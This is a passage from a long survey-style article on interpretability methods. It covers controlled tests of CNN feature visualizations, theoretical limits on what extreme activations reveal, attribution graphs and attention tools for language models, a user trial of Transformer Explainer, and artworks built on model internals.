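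Ding and colleagues write that this property "closely parallels" high-low frequency detectors and may be common to biological and artificial vision. The parallel is a reasonable analogy, but they didn't show the same images to GoogLeNet's detectors and the mouse neurons or measure how similar their responses were, and the preference for boundaries comes from the model rather than from recordings. For the mouse neurons, the texture can also shift on one side while the pattern on the other must stay in place, which isn't part of the definition of GoogLeNet's detectors. The study didn't set out to test a prediction from the Circuits articles, because its method would have revealed other kinds of invariance just as well.

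The researchers also studied how the neurons connect, much as the Circuits researchers had read GoogLeNet's weights. They used a dataset that combines recordings from a mouse with a microscopic map of the connections between its neurons. Neurons tended to tolerate more variation in their images than the neurons that sent them signals. On an index from 0 (no tolerance) to 1 (an idealized neuron that responds to stripes in any position), the average increase was 0.16 for connected pairs and 0.14 for pairs that were close together but not connected. This small difference is based on the outgoing connections of only 19 neurons. It also concerns tolerance in general, so it doesn't explain how a mouse neuron comes to prefer fine detail on one side.

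## Controlled tests of what feature visualizations show, 2020–2026

The experiments on mice and monkeys tested whether synthesized images excite neurons. They did not test whether the images help people understand what a neuron does, and for artificial networks, researchers had mostly judged this by looking at the pictures. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reported the first controlled test of this question for channels inside a classifier. The team worked in Tübingen and included Matthias Bethge, who had helped to develop style transfer.

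### Choosing between two photographs

Participants saw two ImageNet photographs, one from among those that activate a certain GoogLeNet channel most and one from among those that activate it least. They had to pick the strongly activating one. In two of the three conditions, they could consult nine strongly and nine weakly activating reference images. These were synthetic images made with the method from *Feature Visualization* in one condition, and natural exemplars, which the researchers had intended only as a baseline, in the other. The third condition had no references. Guessing would be right half the time.

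Ten people took part in the first experiment. They chose correctly in 82% of trials with synthetic images and 92% with natural exemplars, and were close to chance without references. On the trials they got right, they answered about 3.7 seconds faster with natural exemplars and much more often said they were very confident.

A second experiment, with 23 people, varied how many references they saw.

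| References | Correct with natural exemplars | Correct with synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| One strongly activating image | 73% | 64% |
| Nine strongly and nine weakly activating images | 91% | 72% |

The experiment in the bottom row used the same set-up as the first. Natural exemplars scored about the same as before, but synthetic images scored ten points lower, so the lead of natural exemplars is better established than the 82% score for synthetic images.

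People who knew neural networks well did no better than people who didn't. Participants did only slightly better on hand-picked channels than on random ones, although critics had suspected that published pictures look convincing because researchers pick the clearest ones. The difference was not statistically significant, but ten people are too few to rule out a modest effect.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) later revealed a flaw in the task. It repeated the task with two newer classifiers, but replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of the ranking, which give almost no information about the channel. Participants' accuracy should have fallen to 50%, but it was 60.0% for one classifier and 53.6% for the other, apparently because they could rule out whichever photograph resembled the weakly activating references. This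 shortcut can't explain why natural exemplars did better in 2020, because they also did better when no weakly activating images were shown.

Another objection is that photographs naturally help people recognize similar photographs. Borowski and colleagues replied that people mainly want to know how a network behaves on real photographs, so a test should use them. The reply is fair, but participants could still be right for the wrong reason. If a channel responds to grass and all nine exemplars show dogs on grass, someone who looks for a dog will often choose correctly while misunderstanding the channel.

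### Hiding part of the photograph

Olah and colleagues had argued that synthetic images have an advantage in this situation. Because the program adds only what raises the activation, the image should separate the cause of a response (the grass) from things that merely tend to accompany it (the dog). In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) turned this argument into a prediction that someone who knows what causes a response should be able to tell how the response changes when part of the photograph disappears.

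The researchers took a photograph that strongly activates a GoogLeNet channel and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square of uniform colour covering part of the image. The square was placed where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more. The instructions didn't mention channels, only a machine that "favours" certain images. The researchers recruited 323 people online, and each saw one kind of reference image or none.

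| Information available | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| No references | 60% |
| Nine synthetic images | 68% |
| Natural exemplars, alone, partly blurred or mixed with synthetic images | 66–67% |
| Fixed rule: choose the copy whose main object is least hidden | 63% |

Synthetic images helped, but no more than the alternatives did. A person who ignored the channel and always kept the main object visible would have done nearly as well. Lack of effort probably doesn't explain this, since two of the researchers took the test and scored only one to six points higher than the online participants.

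The experiment is less decisive about fine distinctions. On an image of the size GoogLeNet takes, the square covers about a sixth of the area, so it would often hide a dog's eye and much of its face together. Synthetic images are supposed to be good for distinctions like the one between eye and face. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed square limits precision, and found that people did better when the two positions differed more in their effect.

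Synthetic images did sometimes help researchers find a cause. Pictures without eyes led researchers to correct the first reading of unit 143, and baseball stitching in an activation atlas led to patches that changed a classifier's answers. Specialists studied particular pictures at length in both cases, and then ran an experiment for the baseball. The Tübingen study tested what people learn from a brief look at nine images of a randomly chosen channel, and found no sign of the claimed advantage under those conditions.

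### Whether a synthetic cat is processed like a cat

Tests with human participants measure what feature visualizations convey to people. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) devised a check without participants. If a synthetic image for the class "cat" shows how GoogLeNet recognizes cats, it should activate much the same units throughout the network as photographs of cats do. The team used images generated for the final class scores because researchers know what each unit at that stage is supposed to detect.

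For each layer, they compared the activations from two images using Spearman's rank correlation. This method ranks the activations from strongest to weakest for each image and measures how well the two rankings agree. They then put the result on a scale between two reference points:

score = (r_synthetic − r_different) / (r_same − r_different)

Here r_synthetic is the average correlation between a synthetic image and photographs of its class, r_same is the correlation between photographs of the same class, and r_different is the correlation between photographs of different classes. Suppose that in some layer two cat photographs correlate at 0.5, and a cat photograph and an aeroplane photograph correlate at 0.3. If a synthetic cat image correlates with cat photographs at 0.35, its score is 0.25.

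The similarity score was around zero through the first two thirds of GoogLeNet's layers. By this measure, a synthetic cat was no more similar to photographs of cats than photographs of pizza or aeroplanes were. The score rose in the last third. Two other similarity measures gave the same pattern.

The rise near the end is expected, because the program had optimized the images for the final score. The result in the earliest layers is not very surprising either, since those layers respond to colours and edges, and synthetic images have strange colours and no ordinary background. The middle layers are the main problem for feature visualization, because Olah and colleagues had described channels there as responding to parts of objects.

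Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images, but their evidence supports a slightly narrower claim. The score compares the whole pattern of activations in a layer, so an image could activate the same ear and whisker channels as a photograph and still score near zero because it also activated hundreds of others. The images they tested visualize final classes, so the result doesn't directly concern visualizations of channels such as the curve detectors. It does count against treating a synthetic image as representative of a typical photograph of its class. The researchers recommend that anyone proposing a new visualization method run the same check.

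They also showed that someone with access to a network can make its feature visualizations misleading while barely changing how it processes photographs, so outside auditors shouldn't rely on the visualizations.

### What the highest point leaves open

The same paper contains a theorem about what someone can infer from a feature visualization. Activation maximization searches for the image x that produces the highest activation, f(x), and minimization searches for the image that produces the lowest. The theorem concerns how well someone who knows only these two images and their activations can predict f(x) for a new image.

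A function with a single input shows the difficulty. Suppose f has its lowest value, 0, at x = 0 and its highest value, 1, at x = 1. It might stay near 0 until x is almost 1 and then rise sharply, or it might rise sharply straight away and stay near 1. The two functions have the same highest and lowest points, but at x = 0.5 one is about 0 and the other about 1. The safest prediction is 0.5, which is wrong by about 0.5 in either case.

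The theorem extends this to functions of many inputs, including neural networks. For any way of making predictions from the two extreme points, some function has exactly those extremes and a largest error of at least

(f_max − f_min) / 2

Geirhos and colleagues prove that predicting f(x) from a function's maximum and minimum is no better than always guessing the midpoint, even if the function can only rise as its inputs increase. They also prove that the two extremes can't guarantee a correct answer to the easier question of whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Predictions are reliable only under strong assumptions, for instance if f is a straight line with one input or if there is a known limit on how quickly it changes.

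The proof shows that feature visualizations can't guarantee correct predictions of a channel's responses, but they may still give useful predictions for the networks people train. The problematic function in the proof may be very different from a channel in GoogLeNet, and participants in the 2020 experiment predicted responses well above chance, although only for photographs at the two extremes of response. The same reasoning applies to a handful of natural exemplars, which can't guarantee how a channel will respond to any other photograph.

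Researchers usually have more evidence than the images that produce extreme activations. To study curve detectors, for example, they also used drawings, rotated photographs and the network's weights. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization for exploration, not confirmation, and combining it with other methods. Olah and colleagues had written in 2017 that feature visualization alone "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding", so the two groups disagree less about good practice than the title *Don't trust your eyes* suggests.

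### Does a readable picture have to be less accurate?

Fabian Offert and Peter Bell raised a more basic objection, which applies even if viewers learn something from the pictures. Their argument about "perceptual bias" has three premises:

1. When a program maximizes a unit's activation without constraints, it usually produces fine noise that means nothing to people.
2. To get a readable picture, researchers have to add constraints.
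3. Every such constraint moves the picture away from the way the network itself represents the world.

Offert and Bell conclude that a feature visualization becomes less faithful to the network as it becomes more readable. They regard such pictures as illustrations of machine vision, not traces of it in the way a photograph is a trace of a scene.

The first two premises fit what the Distill researchers found. For the third, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, supply some mathematics. Maximizing a(x) − λR(x), the activation minus a penalty, gives the same image as maximizing

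exp(a(x)) × exp(−λR(x))

The second factor works like a prior, an assumption the researcher makes in advance about what images look like. Suppose a patch of noise has an activation of 10 and a penalty of 6, while a dog's face has an activation of 8 and a penalty of 1. With λ = 0, the noise scores higher, by 10 to 8. With λ = 1, the face scores higher, by 7 to 4. The network responds more to the noise in both cases, and only the researcher's choice of λ has changed.

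Whether this makes the picture less accurate depends on what someone wants to know. If they want to know everything that can excite the unit, the noise is part of the answer and the penalty hides it. If they want to know how the unit responds to photographs, the noise is of little use and the face may be a better guide. Photographs are the most readable images of all, and they were the best references in the Tübingen experiment, so readability doesn't always reduce accuracy. The trade-off that Offert and Bell describe therefore applies to a network's full range of possible inputs, but it doesn't generally hold for the inputs most users care about.

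Their own case study also counts against a strong version of the third premise. They generated readable pictures for classes in a later relative of GoogLeNet and picked out some that looked odd. The picture for "fence" seemed to include people behind the fence. They checked the 1,300 training photographs for that class and found a few of people confined behind fences. The picture for "sunglasses" contained reflected landscapes, and the training photographs included many close-ups with the surroundings mirrored in the lenses. The pictures would be unlikely to reveal these patterns in the training photographs if they were unrelated to what the network had learned.

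Offert and Bell accept that the pictures can be useful in this way if people keep their limits in mind. For example, they first took the reflected landscapes for deserts, but later decided they had read this into the picture. They also proposed that a person behind a fence makes an image more fence-like to the classifier, but they didn't test this on the classifier. Their evidence was a Google image search that returned an article on chain-link fencing for a photograph dominated by a person, and they couldn't verify that Google's system had learned from ImageNet. They could have tested the idea directly by showing the classifier photographs of people with the fences removed, much like the test Neuhaus and colleagues later ran with bird feeders.

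### Images tuned to please

Researchers choose their penalties partly by looking at the results, so they may tune images to suit human viewers. Borowski and colleagues raised this concern when they called feature visualizations as much art and engineering as science. It has since become more pressing because newer methods are explicitly designed to produce pictures that people can understand.

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches the activations of real photographs instead of maximizing an activation, as earlier methods did. The program collects photographs that suit the unit under study and records the activations they produce in several layers. It then adjusts a new image until its activations have a similar distribution. To compare two sets of activations, it sorts both and pairs them in order, starting with the largest. If a channel has activations of 5, 1 and 3 in the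 new image and 9, 2 and 4 in the photographs, the program pulls the 5 towards 9, the 3 towards 4 and the 1 towards 2. This matching method comes from research on style transfer. It discourages the repeated eyes and snouts typical of older pictures, because photographs seldom produce so many strong activations in one channel.

The results are easier to recognize, and a user study favoured them over those of earlier methods. But the reference photographs for a class such as "candle" all show candles, so viewers recognize a candle in the new image partly because of how people labelled the photographs. Görgün and colleagues criticize image generators for a similar ambiguity, and the Distill researchers avoided generators for the same reason.

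Zhou and colleagues do use a generator, a diffusion model, but they state exactly what they want from it. They start from the distribution of natural images, p(x), and make each image more or less likely according to its activation:

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(βa(x))

Suppose 90% of natural images leave a feature at 0 and the other 10% activate it at 2. With β = 1, the second group's weight rises from 0.1 to about 0.74, so it makes up about 45% of the new distribution. A larger β would increase that share. The program draws images from this distribution, so it shows a range of typical images that activate the feature instead of one extreme example.

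They tested the method on 100 features of DINOv3, a recent vision model. Four people and two AI models rated sets of four pictures from 1 to 4 for how clear and informative they were, without knowing which method had produced them. The people gave the new method an average of 2.92, compared with 1.95 for a method that searches for text prompts and 1.92 for MACO, a newer form of activation maximization that fixes the strength of each wave in the image and adjusts only its position. The comparison is fairer than most because the researchers had tuned all three methods to reach similar activations.

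Still, the raters judged whether a picture was clear, and nobody checked whether they interpreted it correctly. A diffusion model is good at making clear pictures, whatever the feature responds to. The raters' descriptions also agreed slightly more with one another for the new method, but the raters could agree and still be wrong. Zhou and colleagues warn that a preference for natural images may hide unnatural patterns that matter to the network. Asking the raters to predict the feature's response to new photographs would show whether the clearer pictures are also more accurate.

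### Are newer models easier to understand?

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used this kind of prediction task, a choice between two photographs, to compare nine models. Neither larger models nor models trained on more data were easier to interpret, and the latest models seemed harder to interpret than older ones. The shortcut that Colin and colleagues discovered complicates the comparison because it helps more with some models than with others. For example, ResNet-50 had scored 83% and ViT-B/32 80%, but without useful references people reach 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, so ViT-B/32 shows the larger improvement.

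For their main study, Colin and colleagues therefore replaced the choice with two tasks that have no wrong alternative to eliminate. They studied six vision transformers, networks that divide an image into small patches and pass information between the patches. They used sparse autoencoders to split each model's activations into features, and selected those that mattered most for classifying a fixed set of 559 images. Participants saw a synthetic image of a feature, nine photographs that activate it strongly, and heatmaps showing where it is active in each photograph.

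In the first task, participants clicked where they thought the feature would be active in a new photograph. The researchers converted each click into a score. For a click on a spot with above-average activation, the formula is

s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − p_μ) / (1 − p_μ)

Here p is the share of the image with weaker activation than the chosen spot, and p_μ is the share with weaker activation than the average. If p is 0.9 and p_μ is 0.6, the score is 0.875. A spot with average activation scores 0.5, however much of the image the feature covers.

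In the second task, participants described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers used CLIP to measure how well each description fitted the photographs, and also measured how closely different people's descriptions agreed. In all, they analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

| Model | Trained on | Where (average spot = 50) | Fit of description (chance = 0.19) | Agreement | Confidence |
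|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | labelled images | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | labelled images | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | images alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | images and captions | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | images and captions | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

The bottom four are foundation models, general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. All four did worse on both tasks than ViT-B, the older type of model closest to them in size. People were most confident about DINOv2, although its features ranked last for both location and agreement. This is direct evidence for Leavitt and Morcos's warning that a picture can make people feel they understand something when they don't.

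Colin and colleagues also conclude that interpretability is unrelated to a model's capability. Their evidence for this is much weaker, because it comes from only six models. The correlations between interpretability and accuracy, both on ImageNet and on labelling the regions of an image, were all negative, between −0.48 and −0.77. With so few models, even −0.77 is not statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a real trade-off. The clearest positive result is that people did better on models whose features are active in small, well-defined areas. DINOv3, whose training encourages such features, did better than DINOv2 on every measure except confidence.

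The study doesn't isolate the contribution of the synthetic image, because every participant saw it together with photographs and heatmaps. A low score could also mean that the sparse autoencoder was a poor fit for that model, not that the model is hard to understand.

### Testing the features themselves

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) compares how easy sparse autoencoder features and neurons are to understand. The researchers and 16 non-specialists looked at units from every layer of a vision transformer, without knowing which were which, and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether each was interpretable. Both groups rated the features higher in all layers. The researchers also labelled about 6,600 features by hand and found curve detectors, each tuned to a particular angle, which supports the claim in *Zoom In* that similar features form in different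 networks. However, the ratings are based on people's impressions, and the results for DINOv2 give some reason to distrust those.

Testing predictions on thousands of features is expensive. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) describes a cheaper way to check text labels for neurons, by choosing more carefully which images to show people and combining their answers statistically. This cut the estimated cost of a study from $108,000 to $720, which made it affordable to compare five labelling methods. Linear Explanations performed best by a sizeable margin.

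In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) tried replacing most of the human work with a language model. Their program divides each photograph into 16 squares and writes a caption for every square. From the captions and activations for five photographs, a language model guesses what a feature responds to. It then uses that guess to predict the activations in ten other photographs. The feature's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

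On this test, the average score for a sparse autoencoder ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, depending on the autoencoder, the vision model and the photographs. The researchers compared these scores with common measures of sparse autoencoder quality, such as how few features are active at once and how accurately the autoencoder rebuilds the original activations. None of these measures correlated strongly with the new score, so a good result on one of them is little evidence that people, or a language model, can tell what the features mean.

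The new score may not be a reliable substitute for human judgement either. In the researchers' user study, the language model's scores correlated with people's at 0.62, but this result comes from only 14 images and two features, "branches" and "water". The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87, so the true correlation could be very weak or strong.

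## Interfaces and artworks built on newer interpretability methods, 2021–2026

Anthropic began the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of interactive articles about language models, less than six months after Distill stopped publishing. According to RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automated copy of the series' news feed, the first full paper appeared on 22 December 2021, and the work builds heavily on Distill's Circuits articles. The next day the team released PySvelte, which helps researchers who program in Python make interactive web diagrams.

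Feature visualization uses synthetic images and doesn't carry over to words, so the new articles identify a feature mainly by passages of real text in which it is active and by the words it makes more or less likely to come next.

### How a language model moves information

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers. It passes these lists through a stack of blocks and produces a score for every token that could come next.

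Each block has two main parts. In the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), ordinary neurons process each token separately. In the attention layer, units called heads carry information between tokens. A head computes a query, a key and a value for every token, and its output at token i is

outputᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ

The sum runs over token i and the tokens before it. The value of token j is vⱼ, and αᵢⱼ is the attention weight, which is larger when the query of i matches the key of j more closely. The weights add up to one. If a head gives weights of 0.9 and 0.1 to two tokens with values of 2 and 10, the output is 1.8 + 1.0 = 2.8. The second token supplies more than a third of the output despite its small weight.

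### Golden Gate Claude

In May 2024, Anthropic's researchers reported using a sparse autoencoder to extract many features from Claude 3 Sonnet, including one that was active on text about the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic then briefly let the public chat with Golden Gate Claude, a version of the model in which this feature was fixed far above its normal range. It brought the bridge into answers to unrelated questions. Willison called it "delightful" in a blog post the following year, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*.

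It was also an experiment whose result anyone could see without a diagram. If the feature's label was right, turning the feature up should make the model write about the bridge, and it did. This is stronger evidence for the label than a list of passages in which the feature is active.

As with Broad's generated church, though, an extreme setting shows what a feature can do but doesn't show its role when someone asks an ordinary question about San Francisco. Anthropic also chose a feature with an easily recognizable effect, so its success is little evidence that the other features are labeled accurately.

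### Reading an attribution graph

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues tried to show how features work together on a single prompt. In one example, they gave a small 18-layer model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it completed the acronym with "DAG". They drew the steps in between as an interactive diagram called an attribution graph.

To make one, researchers first train a transcoder. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, so it can replace the MLP. The program runs the prompt through this replacement and records which features are active.

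| Part of the graph | What it stands for |
|---|---|
| Token node | one token of the prompt |
| Feature node | one transcoder feature, active at one token |
| Error node | the part of an MLP's output that the transcoder failed to reproduce |
| Output node | a token the model might produce next |
| Edge | the direct effect of one node on another |

The strength of the edge from feature s to feature t is

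Aₛₜ = aₛwₛₜ

where aₛ is the activation of s and wₛₜ is the strength of the connection on this prompt. If s has an activation of 3 and the connection is 0.5, the edge is 1.5. If t's only other incoming edge is −0.5, its total input is 1.0, and t is active if that exceeds its threshold.

A reader can hover over or click on a node to see the texts behind its label, follow edges backwards from the answer, and select nodes to form a smaller graph. A "supernode" combines similar features. For example, the model has three features that respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, but the researchers treated them as one because only the initial D matters on this prompt. In their simplified diagram, three main paths lead from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote the right initials, and then to "DAG".

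Ameisen and colleagues treat such a diagram as a hypothesis. They tested this one by reversing the features for each word in the original model. This weakened the features for that word's initial, as expected from the diagram.

Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for 36 + 59 has one path for the last digit of the sum and others for its approximate size. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. Suppressing the 9 in 59 should then have given 92, from 6 plus 6, but the model answered 91, so this explanation doesn't fit both results. The tens digit stayed the same both times, which suggests that the paths are separate.

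### What the drawing leaves out

The simple diagrams are summaries that people made by hand. A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. A program removes the less influential nodes, which by default cuts the total number of nodes by a factor of about ten and the share of behaviour explained by about 20%. The remaining graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. The researchers then decide which features belong together, because no automatic method they tried could produce all the groupings they needed.

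The graph also describes a substitute for the model. The best substitute for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the model on only 50% of a test set, although this set left out the easiest tokens. For each graph, the researchers add corrections that make the substitute's outputs match the model's exactly on that prompt, but the substitute may still reach them by different steps. In one fairly encouraging check, the influence of one feature on another in the graphs correlated at 0.72 with the effect of switching off the first feature in the real model. But when the researchers compared how changes spread through the substitute and the real model, the differences grew considerably from layer to layer.

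The corrections appear as error nodes, which have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. In one example, someone asks for password-stealing software in scrambled capitals and the model refuses. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so nobody can trace the refusal to its cause.

The most serious omission concerns attention. The researchers hold the attention weights αᵢⱼ at the values they had on that prompt, which keeps every edge a simple product, so the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why. Given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off at "Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but does not show that an attention head singled out that word because it had followed "Aunt". In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows the letter B being copied but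 not how the model picked out 1945. Ameisen and colleagues call the graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases.

Inactive features don't appear either, even when their inactivity matters. The researchers found features for declining to answer, which other features suppress when a question is about someone well known. A graph of the answer would normally omit them.

### Graphs that readers can make themselves

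On 29 May 2025, two participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme released a library for making these graphs, according to the company's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). Decode Research connected it to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models. Visitors can enter a prompt, generate a graph for a small open model such as Gemma 2 2B, then label and share the graph. According to PyPI's *circuit-tracer*, users can also set features to any value and see how the model's output changes.

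Circuit Tracer comes closer than most interactive articles to Bret Victor's ideal of a document that readers can use to rebut its author. A reader who doubts a feature's label can switch the feature off and see whether the model's answer changes. This works only for models with public weights, so readers can explore Anthropic's graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku but can't repeat the experiments.

By 2026 others had begun to add the missing attention information to these graphs. In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced graphs for the model Qwen3-1.7B that use a method from the research group OpenMOSS. Attention features appear as triangles among the circles, and selecting one shows the pairs of query and key features that made it attend to a particular token, the kind of information missing from the "Aunt Sally" graph.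 They also released a viewer for an OpenAI model with very few connections, which simplifies the network itself as well as the drawing. They warned that this work had not been fully validated.

Anthropic built its own tool, *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), for studying attention heads across many texts. Users choose a head from a scatter plot and hover over a word to see which earlier words the head attends to from that word. One head puzzled the researchers because it attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", the team Kidd is better known for. They began to suspect that the head linked things that don't belong together.

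To test this, they wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one was foreign. In 98% of them, the head's attention from the country's name was stronger to the foreign city than to any of the other four. This meets the standard for a finding, because the researchers noticed something odd in a display, turned it into a prediction and tested it on new sentences. The finding is limited, because many of the head's ordinary examples don't fit the pattern and some have nothing to do with places.

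The display was misleading for a second head, which attends from the last digits of a year to the first, for instance from 776 to 1 in 1776. Everything on screen suggested that it did so for all years from 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers tried the years one by one, the strong response stopped at 1986. Neuronpedia opened HeadVis to the public for 37 models in June 2026 (Lin and Chanin, 2026, *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*).

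In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) largely replaced pictures with prose. One copy of Claude learns to describe an activation in words, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Anthropic judges the description by how accurate the rebuilt activation is. This tests whether the description is useful to the second copy, but a person may understand the same words differently.

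### A trial of Transformer Explainer

Unlike these tools, *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is for people who don't already know how a transformer works. It runs GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, in the user's web browser. The user types some text, and coloured bands show each token's numbers flowing from left to right through the network. Queries are blue, keys are red, and the attention scores they produce together are purple. The tool shows one block and one head at a time to keep the picture readable, and users can click on a part to see the arithmetic.

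At the end of the flow, users can adjust how the model picks the next token. One slider sets the temperature, T, which changes the probability of token i:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the score the network gives the token. If two candidate tokens score 2 and 1, the first has a 73% chance of being chosen at T = 1, 88% at T = 0.5 and 62% at T = 2. A user who moves the slider can see that it changes only how evenly probability is spread across the tokens, although people often describe it as a control for creativity.

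In a preliminary study with 145 people, 74% preferred the tool to a blog post, but some didn't know where to look first. The tool left users in a sandbox, the problem Victor described. The researchers added a 20-step guide, which participants in the main trial rated as the tool's most helpful feature.

For that trial, the researchers recruited people online who were interested in generative AI but knew little about it. They randomly assigned each person to use the tool, read a popular blog post about GPT-2, or watch a video series by 3Blue1Brown, a mathematics channel. They trimmed the post and the videos to cover the same ideas. Participants had up to 45 minutes, then took a closed-book quiz with seven multiple-choice questions. The analysis covered 90 people, 30 in each group.

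| Result for Transformer Explainer | Against the blog | Against the video |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz answers correct | higher (p = 0.021) | higher (p = 0.021) |
| Own rating of understanding | higher (p = 0.006) | similar |
| Rating of the learning experience | higher (p = 0.026) | higher (p = 0.033) |

People who used the tool got 73.3% of the answers right, or 154 out of 210. The paper's text gives no effect sizes or average scores for the other two groups, so the p-values support an advantage but don't show its size. The p-values come from one-sided tests, which look only for a result in the tool's favour. Two-sided tests would roughly double them. The quiz result would stay just under the usual 0.05 threshold, but the ratings of the learning experience would not.

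The researchers excluded 38 of the original 128 participants, mostly for not paying attention. This was reasonable, but it happened after people had used their assigned material, so the comparison could be skewed if the exclusions removed more struggling learners from one group than another. The quiz immediately followed the lesson, so it did not measure how much people remembered a week later.

The detailed results offer some evidence that interaction helped. The tool's users did significantly better than blog readers on temperature and sampling, which they could try for themselves. They did comparatively badly on the MLP, the only topic without interactive elements of its own. But the tool also had a guide, animation and a consistent visual style, and the trial can't separate their effects. A version with the same pictures and text but no controls would be a better comparison.

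People who watched the video rated their understanding about as highly as people who used the tool, but they scored no better on the quiz than people who read the blog. Colin and colleagues found a similar gap between confidence and understanding with DINOv2.

### What GPT-2 can teach about newer models

Cho and colleagues chose GPT-2 partly because more advanced models have a similar architecture. Someone who has followed how data moves through GPT-2 has learned that models work with tokens, that attention combines information from different parts of a text, and that the network produces probabilities from which a program picks one token at a time. This knowledge remains useful for understanding the more advanced models.

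Knowing GPT-2's data flow helps much less in understanding why a current system gives a particular answer. Companies now train models further to follow instructions, use other software and write out long chains of reasoning, and none of that is visible in GPT-2. Even for GPT-2, the bands show where numbers go but not what they represent. Finding out how a model completes "DAG" requires something like an attribution graph. The trial tested knowledge of the general design and didn't ask participants to explain or predict the behaviour of a newer model.

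Brendan Bycroft's *LLM Visualization* guides visitors step by step through a three-dimensional model of the same architecture. Cho and colleagues object that it shows so much mathematical detail at once that beginners may feel overwhelmed, and that visitors can't enter their own text. They made a rival tool, and their trial didn't include Bycroft's. Seeing the whole network may give a better sense of its scale than seeing one attention head at a time, and someone who wants to check every operation may prefer it.

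### Atlas of Perception

Artists also used the newer methods. For *Atlas of Perception* (2025), White reversed the procedure of Perception Engines, which had started from labels people had chosen. He took about fifty visual concepts from inside SigLIP, a Google model trained to match images with text, made animated pictures of them, and then named them. He told Elliott that the names were whimsical nicknames, used to avoid having to say "Concept 1182".

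The work is a flower-like sculpture made of screens that radiate from the centre and show a spinning, interlocking image. It premiered at a computer vision conference in Nashville in June 2025. White wanted a form with no logical beginning or end, and thought feature visualizations deserved a grander presentation than the modest sketches in which they usually appear.

White's one rule was that every image must be "self-activating", meaning that it activates the concept it represents. He checked this for each picture in the finished work. If he nicknames a concept "feathers", for example, he can't use a picture of feathers unless it activates that concept in SigLIP.

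Few artworks about neural networks come with such a check, but passing it proves only that the picture activates the concept. A different picture might activate it more strongly, and so might photographs that look nothing like White's image. Olah and colleagues' misleading first picture of unit 143 would also have passed. The rule also doesn't test the nicknames, which matters for SigLIP because people in Colin and colleagues' study found its features especially hard to describe.

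White compares the concepts to red, green and blue, the primary colours a screen mixes to make all its others, and suggests that computer vision has a similar fixed set of "primary visual concepts". The comparison is attractive but misleading about the number, because researchers choose how many features to extract from a model, whereas engineers built screens with three primaries. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues trained versions with between 300,000 and 30 million features.

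### Altering a diffusion model from inside

White displays what is inside a model, while other artists learn about a model by interfering with it. *Explainability-in-Action* presents a plugin that brings network bending to ComfyUI, a program in which users build an image generator by connecting boxes on a screen. The boxes correspond to stages of a diffusion model. CLIP turns the prompt into numbers, a network called a UNet repeatedly estimates the noise to remove, and a decoder turns the result into pixels.

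The plugin lets an artist alter any of these stages. To bend the UNet, the artist opens a tree diagram of its layers, selects one and chooses an operation, such as adding noise to its activations or rotating them. The program then applies the operation at every denoising step. Another box displays the activations of the chosen layer, so the artist can compare them with and without the change.

In the paper's example, the researchers rotated activations in several layers of Stable Diffusion 1.4 while it generated a portrait. They kept the prompt, the random starting noise and the other settings the same, so any difference between the portraits must come from the rotation. But the example covers only one prompt and one noise sample, and a layer that changes the face in this portrait might change the background in another.

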